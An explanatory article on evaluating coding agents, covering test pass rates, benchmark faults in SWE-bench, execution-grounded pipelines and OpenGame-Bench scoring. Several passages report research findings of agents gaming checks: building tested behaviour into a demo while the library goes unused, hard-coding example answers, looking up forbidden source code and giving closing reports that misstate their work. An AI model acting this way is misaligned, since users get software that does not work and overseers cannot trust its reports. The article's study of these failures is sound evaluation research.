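# Evaluating coding agents by running what they build: build health, usability and fit to the request

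## What a coding agent is and how its work is tested

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a terminal, a file editor and often a web browser, to write or change software. Researchers usually evaluate an agent by running prewritten tests on its code and reporting the share that pass, known as the test pass rate. In a newer method, execution-grounded evaluation, they build the agent's software, run it and judge how it behaves in use. They have applied this method mostly to web applications and browser games that the agent must build entirely from a written request.

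### What the agent receives, does and hands over

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns it into an agent. Missing Semester's *Agentic Coding*, a lecture from an MIT course on programming tools, explains that the harness treats certain outputs of the model as requests to use a tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. In the lecture's example, an agent is asked to turn a short Python script into a proper command-line program. It opens the file, edits it, and runs a type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data. If the checker reports an error, the agent edits the file again. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the same model can score higher or lower in a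 different harness.

A coding agent's input and output depend on the task. To repair a fault, the agent receives an existing codebase and a description of the fault, and it produces a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change. To build a new application, it receives little more than a description of what the user wants, and it must produce a complete project with source files, images, settings and a way to start the application.

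Agents also write a closing message about their work, but it is poor evidence of whether the work succeeded. Anthropic separates the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An agent can also report that a web form works when it does nothing, so a person or a program has to check the form.

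### Unit tests, end-to-end tests and hidden tests

A guesthouse website might have a booking form where a visitor picks arrival and departure dates, types a name, presses "Book" and sees a confirmation with the price. The code would include a function, say `count_nights`, that takes two dates and returns the number of nights between them.

A unit test calls one such piece of code directly. For example, it might give `count_nights` the dates 3 May and 5 May and pass if the answer is 2, without opening the page. An end-to-end test covers the whole path a visitor takes. A script opens the page in a browser, fills in the form, presses the button, and checks that a confirmation appears and that the database has a new booking. Either kind of test is a hidden test if the agent can't see it while working. Hiding tests matters because an agent that knew the expected answer could write a `count_nights`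 that always returns 2.

These are all fixed tests, which somebody wrote in advance and which run the same checks on every submission. Before fixed tests, evaluators compared the text of generated code with the text of a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that very different programs can do the same job, so a text comparison gives a low score to correct code that is written differently. They also found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity. Any program that returns the right answers passes a unit test. Fixed tests are also fast and cheap, and they normally give the same result every time.

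Tests work best for bug fixes in an existing codebase. The best-known example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which is built from bug reports and feature requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. For every task, a human programmer had already solved the problem and contributed tests along with the solution. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes two groups of tests used for grading. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the fix is in, which shows that the fault is gone. The second passes both before and after, which shows that the fix has broken nothing else. The agent's patch has to pass both groups, and the agent sees neither.

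This arrangement relies on the interfaces already being known. An interface here is the agreed way for one piece of code to use another, including the function's name, its inputs and its outputs. Suppose `count_nights` has been in the guesthouse's code for years and returns 3 where it should return 2. The test author knows the file, the function name and the order in which it takes the dates, and can fairly safely assume that a repair won't change these, because the rest of the site calls the same function.

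The assumption sometimes fails even here. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The human programmer's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the task description never mentions it. An agent that fixes the problem but gives its function a different name fails before the tests check any behaviour.

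More careful construction can remove much of this. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real projects, each with its own grader made up mostly of executable checks. Before release, every grader had to give full marks to a reference solution and zero to the untouched code. Nearly half of the tasks also came with extra patches, some valid alternatives and some lazy or adversarial, which the grader had to classify correctly. In November 2026, the top two of the seven models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%. So fixed tests are still a credible way to evaluate changes to existing code, and they can still be hard to pass.

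### When the agent starts from nothing

Suppose the guesthouse has no website, and the owner writes: "Make me a booking site. Guests should see straight away which dates are free." An agent could put all the code in one file or spread it over forty. It could calculate the number of nights in the visitor's browser or on the server, with a function called `nights_between` or without a separate function. The form must send its data to an address on the server, called an endpoint, which could be `/book`, `/api/reservations` or anything else.

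A unit test that imports `count_nights` would fail nearly all of these sites, including the ones that work. A scripted end-to-end test does a little better because it goes through the page, but it still has to find specific elements there. If the script looks for a button labelled "Book" and the agent has labelled it "Reserve", the test fails.

The company Vals AI ran into this problem while making Vibe Code Bench, a benchmark of web applications built from scratch. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) recounts that the team first wanted to use ordinary unit tests but couldn't see how to write them without knowing a project's structure or endpoint names. The team could have specified both in the request, but real users don't write requests like that, so it described the desired functions in plain language and had a model try them out in a browser.

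*GameASG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 47 browser games, instead defines an evaluation interface in its tasks before the agent writes any code, so that the finished game exposes its state in a form that prewritten checks can read. This restores most of the advantages of fixed tests, but the score now partly reflects how well the agent follows a technical specification that the guesthouse owner would never have written. Plain-language requests seem better for learning what people who can't program will get when they ask for an application, although the grader is less predictable.

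A second difficulty, which knowing the interfaces would not solve, is that many requirements are about what a person sees. A unit test can confirm that the code marks 3 May as free, but it can't detect that the calendar shows this in pale grey on white or that a banner covers half of the month. The problem is worse for games, because so much of a game is things moving and reacting over time. In *OpenGame*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that game code can compile and still produce a game that is inert or unplayable, and they consider input-output unit tests a poor match for gameplay.

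### From single functions to whole applications

The benchmarks have grown along with the agents. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 hand-written problems, each requiring a single Python function and checked by an average of 7.7 unit tests. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. SWE-bench followed in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

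Neither still serves as a measure of the strongest models. OpenAI published a cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. It stopped reporting scores on that set in February 2026, after finding that many tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the answers in training. By then, the differences between the top agents already meant little. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, calculates that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because its audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

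Benchmarks for whole applications mostly date from 2025 and 2026. Vibe Code Bench came out in November 2025. *WebGameBench* (2026) followed in May. Its pipeline builds each generated game, serves it as a web page and plays it in a real browser. *OCTAVE* (2026), another benchmark for generated browser games, lists several more that grade complete games, including V-GameGym from 2025 and OpenGame-Bench and GameCraft-Bench from 2026.

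### The parts of an execution-grounded pipeline

An execution-grounded evaluation of the guesthouse site might begin with a script that installs the libraries the project needs, compiles the code, starts the site and waits for the first page to load. If the site starts, a tester, which may be another script or a model, operates it by choosing dates and pressing the button. The pipeline saves screenshots and any error messages along the way. A grader judges this evidence against the request, and a scoring rule combines the verdicts into one or more numbers. Some benchmarks keep separate scores for build health (how far the project installs, compiles, starts, loads and renders without serious errors), usability (whether a person can see, understand and operate the running software) and intent alignment (how far it does what the request asked for). In practice the steps overlap, because a model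 that operates the site will often judge it at the same time.

All of this normally happens inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer with its own files and installed software. This is safer because nobody has checked the generated code. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran Codex's programs in a sandbox so that they couldn't damage the host machine or reach its network. Each attempt should also start without anything left over from earlier ones. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts.

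The browser in such a pipeline is usually headless, which means that it runs without a visible window. Kvitek, in *Chrome Headless mode*, explains that Chrome's headless mode shares its code with the ordinary browser, so a page should behave much as it would on somebody's desk. The pipeline can collect several kinds of evidence from it:

- The page structure, or DOM (Document Object Model), is the browser's own representation of the page in memory. MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* describes it as a logical tree. A script can search this tree for a text field or a button.
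- A screenshot records what would be on the screen. It can contradict the DOM, for instance when a button exists in the tree but sits underneath a banner. Many browser games draw everything onto one canvas, and then the DOM contains almost nothing about the game while the screenshot shows all of it.
- The console log is a list of messages and errors from the page's code as it runs. It may contain a failed request to the server that left no trace on the page.

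Scripts can check the DOM and the console log fairly well, but judging whether a page looks right requires interpreting an image. A VLM judge is a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) that scores screenshots or recordings against written criteria such as "the total price is easy to read". A browser agent operates the page itself by clicking, typing and reading the screen. It works in the same kind of loop as a coding agent, but as a tester.

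A browser agent usually follows a workflow, a written sequence of user steps with expected outcomes. For the guesthouse, a workflow might be to choose 3 to 5 May, enter a name, submit the form, and expect a confirmation for two nights. The workflow doesn't mention any file, function or endpoint, and a browser agent can follow it whether the button is labelled "Book" or "Reserve". A benchmark can still use the same workflow, written in advance, for every submission, as *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) does. The model that interprets the steps provides the flexibility but also introduces much of the risk of error.

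### How a grader can be wrong

A grader is whatever issues the verdict, be it a script, a model or a person. Its verdict can match the truth or miss it in two directions:

| | The software works | The software does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts it** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **Grader rejects it** | False fail | Correct fail |

A booking site that shows "Thank you, see you in May!" but never saves the booking will get a false pass from any grader that checks only the screen. False fails often come from grading requirements that were missing from the request, as with `get_annotation`. Anthropic gives two more examples. In one, the task description didn't specify where to save a script, but the tests checked for it in one particular place. In the other, a grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by more digits. False passes raise a benchmark's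 average score and false fails lower it, so the average can be plausible even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

Filling in the table's columns requires knowing the truth. Usually the best available substitute is a careful person's verdict, which can also be wrong. Krishnan reports that the automated tester was often more persistent than the human testers and found functions that they had marked as missing. Studies therefore tend to report agreement, the share of verdicts on which two graders match. Tran and colleagues measured agreement of 31.8% to 93.6% on single steps, depending on which graders they paired.

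A high agreement figure can also be misleading. If most of the sites in a sample work, a grader that accepts everything will match a careful person most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting the matches expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a site. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The grader that accepts everything would get 0.

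## How passing the tests and delivering the software come apart

A coding agent can pass most or all of its tests and still not deliver the software it was asked for. Sometimes the tests cover too little of the request, and sometimes they are wrong. An agent can also focus on passing the tests and neglect the rest of the request. These problems need different solutions, and better tests would fix only some of them.

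### Most of the tests but few finished jobs

A coding agent can pass a high share of tests and still finish very few jobs. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) measured both. The benchmark places an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gives it 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase. The agent starts with a brief handover note. It has to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records, which sometimes conflict, and then write code that passes hidden tests. On average, six colleagues hold the requirements for an assignment, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

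Xuan tested eleven models in November 2026. The two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that fail on the old code and should pass on the new. But Cornelißen reports that they finished only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments.

Some of this gap arises because the probabilities of meeting each requirement multiply. If an assignment has six requirements and an agent has an independent 63% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all six about 6% of the time (0.63⁶ ≈ 0.06). But this can't explain the whole gap. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, their pass rates rose by about 16 points, but they finished no more assignments. By the same calculation, a rise from 63% to 79% should have raised completion to about 24%. The extra passes must have come mostly in assignments where something else was still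 broken.

The agents also lost track of what they had left to do. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests.

The payments company Stripe published a similar result in the same month. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that coding agents scored 78.1% on average in Stripe's benchmark of payment integrations, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. This gap matters because a partly working integration can be unusable, such as a checkout that charges the customer but loses the order.

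In both benchmarks, the tests detected that the work was unfinished, and readers can see this in the number of completed jobs. Problems are harder to notice when the agent has passed every test.

### Tests that cover too little

The research organisation METR has twice compared test results with the judgement of people reading the code. For its larger review, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. The four reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes) written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. Nearly all of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests.

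Maintainers do not always judge patches consistently, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

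Maintainers gave reasons for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and better tests could in principle have caught these. Others were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, problems that tests of the program's behaviour can't detect.

METR's earlier, smaller review gives a clearer idea of how much work was missing. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and it passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed all the original tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of these four, about a third of the 1.3 hours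 the original programmers had taken on a typical task.

Both reviews are somewhat harsh on the agents. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR says it hasn't found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The reviews also apply the standards of large, mature projects. A guesthouse owner who will never open the code has less reason to care about its documentation than about whether the booking form works.

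The models are also old now. The newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it is unclear whether the gap has closed since then. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports still seeing a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. Lamb reviews code for Apache DataFusion, an open-source project, and gives no count. Many of the submissions probably came from short prompts with little human checking, so they may reflect how people use agents as much as what agents can do.

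A whole benchmark can also cover too little of what its readers want to know. Tran and colleagues compared two models' results on SWE-bench, where the agent changes existing code, with their results on Vibe Code Bench, where it builds an application from a description alone. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by only 2.8 points on SWE-bench, but on Vibe Code Bench they scored 14.85% and 57.57%, a difference of 42.7 points. An agent working from a description of an application can leave out much more than one given a single bug report. In applications that started, the most common failure across all models was that the agent never built a feature the description asked for, which accounted for 46.7% of the failed workflows.

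The comparison slightly disadvantages MiniMax M2.5, which could operate a browser while building but, unlike Claude Opus 4.6, could not see the pages as images. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because switching off vision hardly changed the score of a closely related version of Claude Opus 4.6. SWE-bench scores had also clustered near the top by then, but anyone choosing between these two models to build an application would still have learned almost nothing from their scores on it.

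### Tests that are wrong

OpenAI audited the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, starting with an automated filter that checked each task's instructions, tests and several models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision; this found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both counts may be low.

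The faults push scores in opposite directions:

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| The tests insist on a detail of the code that the instructions never mention | Correct work fails |
| The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce | Correct work fails |
| The tests check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |
| The instructions point towards the wrong behaviour | An agent that follows them fails |

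If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The leading models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lax or because the models matched details they couldn't have worked out from the instructions.

Lax tests seem especially hard to find. The engineers named partial coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. An auditor can look into the failures that an overly strict test produces, but finding a lax test requires thinking of an incomplete solution that would pass it.

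Estimates of how often tests reject good work vary. When METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, they found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. This is far fewer than OpenAI's audits would suggest, but the sample is small and comes from only three projects. Whichever estimate is closer, the remedy is to repair or remove the faulty tests, but that won't help when the tests are sound and the agent has still built the wrong thing.

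### Agents that build for the check

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, June 2026) describes an experiment designed around this possibility. The researchers gave coding agents a working table component written in React, a framework for building web pages, and asked for an equivalent in Angular, another web framework. The agents had to deliver a reusable library that other programmers could add to their own applications. The React version served as the specification, so the agents could find out exactly how the new table should behave.

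Ma and colleagues had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A library has no page of its own, so the tests run against a demo, a small application that is supposed to display the library's table. The original React table passes all 222 tests.

The two agents were GitHub Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool with GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. Under one condition, the agent couldn't run the tests, and Ma and colleagues ran them afterwards. Under another, the agent could run the tests any number of times and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions warned it to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition also gave access to the tests but left out this warning and some other guidance.

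Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library or did the work itself for four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table below gives each run's score out of 222, followed in brackets by how many of the four parts bypassed the library.

| Agent | No access to the tests | Access, with the warning | Access, without the warning |
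|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

Without the tests, both agents wrote real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with their own unit tests, which didn't cover clicking and dragging in a browser. With access to the tests, every agent that ran them scored 221 or 222. (The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 never ran them.) But in seven of those eleven runs, the agent had written at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused.

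Suppose the guesthouse owner orders a booking calendar to install on three websites. The equivalent delivery would be a calendar package that does nothing and a sample page with its own perfect calendar built in.

To confirm that the unused code was unused, Ma and colleagues deleted the working contents of library functions and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, the table still passed all 29 resizing tests. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 fail. Nothing in the agents' closing messages indicated the problem. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent put everything into a single 1,758-line file, with no library, and then reported that it had implemented stand-alone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing.

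Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test" and distinguish it from several related failures. In reward hacking, an agent typically exploits a flaw in the check, such as a leaked answer. In this case, a correct library passes every test and the agent can't read the tests' code. In teaching to the test, a high score exaggerates what the pupil can do. These agents did write the sorting and resizing logic, but they put it where no customer could reuse it. The request was also clear, since the instructions in all 18 runs required reusable parts and ruled out a single large demo.

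The distinction between this and reward hacking is less clear than Ma and colleagues suggest, because the tests did have a gap. None of them checked whether the demo used the library. The agents' behaviour is still a separate cause, because the comparison between conditions shows that no agent took advantage of the gap without first running the tests, even though the gap existed in all 18 runs.

The experiment covers one task with three runs per cell, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. The results also don't justify always keeping tests away from agents. All three Claude runs with the warning ended with a library that was in use and passed every test, a better result than in any run without the tests. But these runs left out the packaging file and the self-written tests that Claude had supplied when it had no access to the provided tests.

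*AgentSWE*, published in October 2026, has evidence from many more tasks. Wang, Qian and colleagues asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly and gets scores and feedback on the two examples. Wang and colleagues then freeze the work and run it on six unseen cases, and a model grades the results against criteria drawn from the requirement.

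Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each of these tasks once. Eleven of the 50 runs ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100. On the unseen cases, the agents from those eleven runs averaged 9.9. One of these agents contained hard-coded answers to its two examples.

Some of this drop comes from the benchmark's design. The unseen cases deliberately include parts of the requirement that the examples don't cover, so an agent can fail them because it is incomplete, even if it wasn't fitted to the examples. Five other tasks, in which the coding agent improves an existing agent, give a cleaner comparison because the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. The average improvement was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that recognised the visible kinds of problem by keyword and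 applied a prepared procedure to each. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that reading the code was a poor substitute for running it. In the tasks that start from nothing, 58.1% of the traced runs on unseen cases failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the delivered agent crashed or timed out. But when a model graded the source code without running it, deliveries that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 and the others 45.8, excluding the weakest of the five models. The coding agents' own reports were somewhat better evidence, but 6 of 42 included a claim that the agent's own records contradicted.

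Removing the examples doesn't solve the problem. In a follow-up on the PDF task, agents with no examples scored 0 on the unseen cases, while agents with two averaged 34.3. Adding two more examples didn't improve the score, and on a slide-making task it lowered the average from 33.5 to 15.2, though with only three runs per condition. Agents evidently need some feedback to build anything that works, but they tend to fit their work to whatever feedback they get.

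### How far better tests can go

Much of this evidence is about tests that could have been better. For changes to existing code, ExpertCrowd-SWE tried its graders on deliberately lazy patches before release. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tests whole programs without prescribing any code structure.

Each of the 200 tasks starts from an existing program, such as the database SQLite or the media converter FFmpeg. The coding agent receives the compiled program and its user documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. It can choose any programming language, file layout and function names.

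A separate agent creates the tests by running the original program with many different inputs and recording what it does. The agent also measures which lines of the original code the tests reach and writes more tests for the lines they miss. An automatic check flags weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program exited without an error. Yang and colleagues then discard any test that the original program doesn't reliably pass or that a dummy program passes.

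This deals with most of the faults that OpenAI's audit found. In a sample of 100 projects, the tests cover 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The check for weak tests cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. Hidden requirements are also rare, because the coding agent can run the original program to see how its own version should behave in any situation. Yang and colleagues looked for tests that use undocumented options and found none.

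The tests are also hard to pass. None of the nine models in the study passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

However, an agent can still aim to pass well-made tests rather than deliver the software. The 222 tests in *Building to the Test* also described the behavior of a working reference program, but Ma and colleagues still received unused libraries. Yang and colleagues hide the tests from the coding agent and let it get feedback from the original program instead. The agent can try any input on that program, so it has no short list of cases to fit. They also had to block internet access. In a trial with access, a panel of models flagged three of the four coding agents for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code, although the instructions forbade cheating. The tests also don't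 cover some qualities, such as speed, so a copy of SQLite could pass them all and be a hundred times slower than the original.

The method suits jobs where a reference exists, such as moving an old program to a new language or replacing a tool whose behaviour users rely on. The guesthouse has no earlier website to run. Even if it had one, tests based on it would require the new site to behave like the old one, including any bugs, when the owner may want a new site because the old one was confusing. The requirement "Guests should see straight away which dates are free" also has no single correct output to record, since many calendars would meet it. For a new application, the evaluator has to work out from the request what should happen.

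## One pipeline from prompt to scores: OpenGame-Bench

OpenGame-Bench derives what a new game should do from the written request alone. Jiang and colleagues published it in April 2026 together with OpenGame, a coding agent that builds browser games. Its 150 prompts each describe a different game. The benchmark scores each finished game from 0 to 100 on Build Health, Visual Usability and Intent Alignment.

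### From the prompt to the scores

The prompts cover platformers, top-down shooters, arcade classics, strategy games and puzzles. They come from public collections of game-jam entries (games made in a few days for an event) and from design briefs written with the help of AI. Each prompt was checked by hand to confirm that a two-dimensional web game could meet it. The agent receives only the prompt, with no starter code or reference game. Each system attempts every prompt three times, which makes 450 runs per system.

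The pipeline first automatically turns the prompt into a structured list of requirements, which the agent doesn't see. A mistake in the list would affect every system that attempts the prompt, so it would distort the scores more than the ranking.

Next, the pipeline builds the project if necessary, serves the folder from a local web server and opens `index.html` in a headless browser. This works with any web technology. A script then operates the game while the pipeline takes screenshots. A run is valid only if the project builds, runs without a fatal error and produces at least one screenshot that isn't empty. The pipeline records all other runs separately as errors and excludes them from the averages.

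Valid runs get their scores as follows:

- **Build Health** covers compiling, loading and rendering. It is a scale because a pass/fail verdict would treat a missing library, a crash in the game's code and a failed network request as the same thing.
- **Visual Usability** combines a calculation on the pixels with a score from a VLM judge. The calculation uses frame entropy and motion.
- **Intent Alignment** is a weighted pass rate. The VLM judge gives a verdict on each requirement in the list, and some requirements count for more than others.

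Frame entropy measures how varied a picture is. The usual formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. An entirely black screen has an entropy of 0, and a screen that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1. With 256 brightness levels, the maximum is 8, when all of them are equally common. Motion detection compares successive frames. The two checks can catch a blank or frozen game with little compute, but random noise has very high entropy, and a scrolling background produces motion even if the game doesn't respond to the player, while a puzzle that correctly waits for the next move produces none. The VLM judge presumably corrects some of these errors.

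Jiang and colleagues define the scores in words but don't give the formulas or weights, or name the judge model. Their appendix includes the prompts for the OpenGame agent but not those for the judge. Nobody could therefore recalculate a score from the published description alone. The code would supply the missing details, but the project's README from April 2026 says only that the evaluation pipeline "will be released soon".

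### An invented example

This example uses the benchmark's general method, but the prompt, weights and deductions are made up. Suppose the prompt is "Make a platformer about a cat on a pier. It runs and jumps with the arrow keys, collects ten fish to win, and loses one of its three lives when it touches a crab."

The agent delivers a game that builds and starts. The browser reports a code error that doesn't stop the game and a missing sound file. The error lowers Build Health by 15 points and the missing file lowers it by 10, so the score is 75.

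The screenshots are varied and the cat moves, so the pixel calculation gives 80. The judge finds the fish hard to see against the water and gives 60. If the judge counts for 70% of the score, Visual Usability is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66.

For Intent Alignment, the judge goes through the requirements:

| Requirement | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat runs and jumps with the arrow keys | 3 | Pass | 3 |
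| Touching a crab costs a life | 3 | Fail | 0 |
| Touching a fish adds one to a counter | 2 | Pass | 2 |
| The screen shows the remaining lives | 1 | Pass | 1 |
| The tenth fish brings up a win screen | 1 | Fail | 0 |

The game gets 6 of 10 points, so its Intent Alignment score is 60. The verdict on the crab is right, because one screenshot shows the cat standing on a crab and the next still shows three lives. The win screen works, but no screenshot shows it because the script collected only two fish, so the judge's verdict on it is a false fail.

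### The results from April 2026

The best system was OpenGame running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares it with three other ways of using the same model and with two models that wrote code without an agent framework. Cursor and qwen-code are general coding agents.

| System | Build Health | Visual Usability | Intent Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenGame | 72.4 | 67.2 | 65.1 |
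| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Cursor | 66.8 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in qwen-code | 63.2 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 58.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 53.6 | 60.2 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 57.0 | 38.9 | 33.5 |

The same model's Intent Alignment score ranges from 50.3 to 65.1 depending on the harness. These models are now several releases old, so the scores are more useful for judging the benchmark than for choosing a model.

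One model can score higher than another on one measure and lower on a different one, so a single average would hide differences between them. DeepSeek V3.2 had slightly better Build Health than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its Visual Usability was 21 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro made better-looking games than GPT-5.1 (60.2 against 52.9), but they matched the request less well (42.1 against 49.4).

The three scores mostly rise and fall together. Jiang and colleagues call them "only partially correlated", but across the 17 systems they tested, the correlation works out to about 0.73 between Build Health and Visual Usability, and about 0.85 between Intent Alignment and each of the other two. This is probably because better systems do better on all three, but some of the overlap may also come from the grading, since a VLM judge contributes to both Visual Usability and Intent Alignment.

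Separate scores are perhaps most useful for finding out what a change to an agent does. OpenGame normally reads a summary of its template code first, then selected source files, then a guide. When Jiang and colleagues switched this off, Build Health fell by 4.6 points and Intent Alignment by 8.6, so the change hurt the games' fit to the prompt more than how well they ran.

### Runs that drop out of the average

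The averages cover only valid runs, so a project gets a Build Health score only if it builds. A score of 72.4 therefore reflects the errors that remained in projects that built and ran, not the percentage of projects that built.

Suppose the agent in the cat example makes two more attempts. One scores 85, 70 and 70, and the other doesn't build. The averages over the valid attempts are 80, 68 and 65. If the failed attempt counted as zero, they would be 53, 45 and 43.

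This can even rank the worse system first. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. System A always delivers a running game, scoring 80 on the easy prompts and 40 on the hard ones, for an average of 60. System B's running games are exactly as good, but four out of five of its hard projects fail to build. In ten runs it gets five scores of 80 and one of 40, so its average is 73.3. System B is never better for the user and often worse, yet it leads by 13 points because most of its hard tasks are left out of the average. If failures counted as zero, its average would be 44.

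Running every task three times reduces this problem if the benchmark averages each task's valid runs first. System B would then get at least one valid run on about 49% of the hard tasks (1 − 0.8³), and its average would be about 67, which is still too high.

The bias can also hurt a system that tries to repair broken projects, as OpenGame does. If OpenGame repairs a project that wouldn't start and the result is a poor game, the game's low score counts toward OpenGame's average, whereas a rival's failed project is left out of the rival's average. So it isn't clear whether the rule helped or hurt OpenGame.

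The main results give only the three averages, not each system's share of valid runs. Multiplying a valid-only average by this share gives the average with failures counted as zero. If every run by Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been valid, OpenGame would lose its lead in Build Health once more than 7.7% of its own runs were invalid. The threshold would be 8.6% for Visual Usability and 9.5% for Intent Alignment. These are modest failure rates for whole applications, but without the shares of valid runs, readers can't tell how close the systems came to these thresholds.

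*WebGameBench* handles this better. It counts a game as unusable if a fault in the game stops it from installing, building or loading. It excludes a run only when the evaluator or its infrastructure failed, and it reports how many runs remain for each system, so readers can work out the worst case. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a usable game in 80 of 104 scored runs, or 76.9%. If the seven runs missing from the 111 tasks were all failures, its rate would be 72.1%, still above the 64.0% that GPT-5.5 could reach at most. The order of the two Claude models is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.6, with 73 usable games in 100 scored runs, could reach 75.7% if all 11 of its missing runs were usable.

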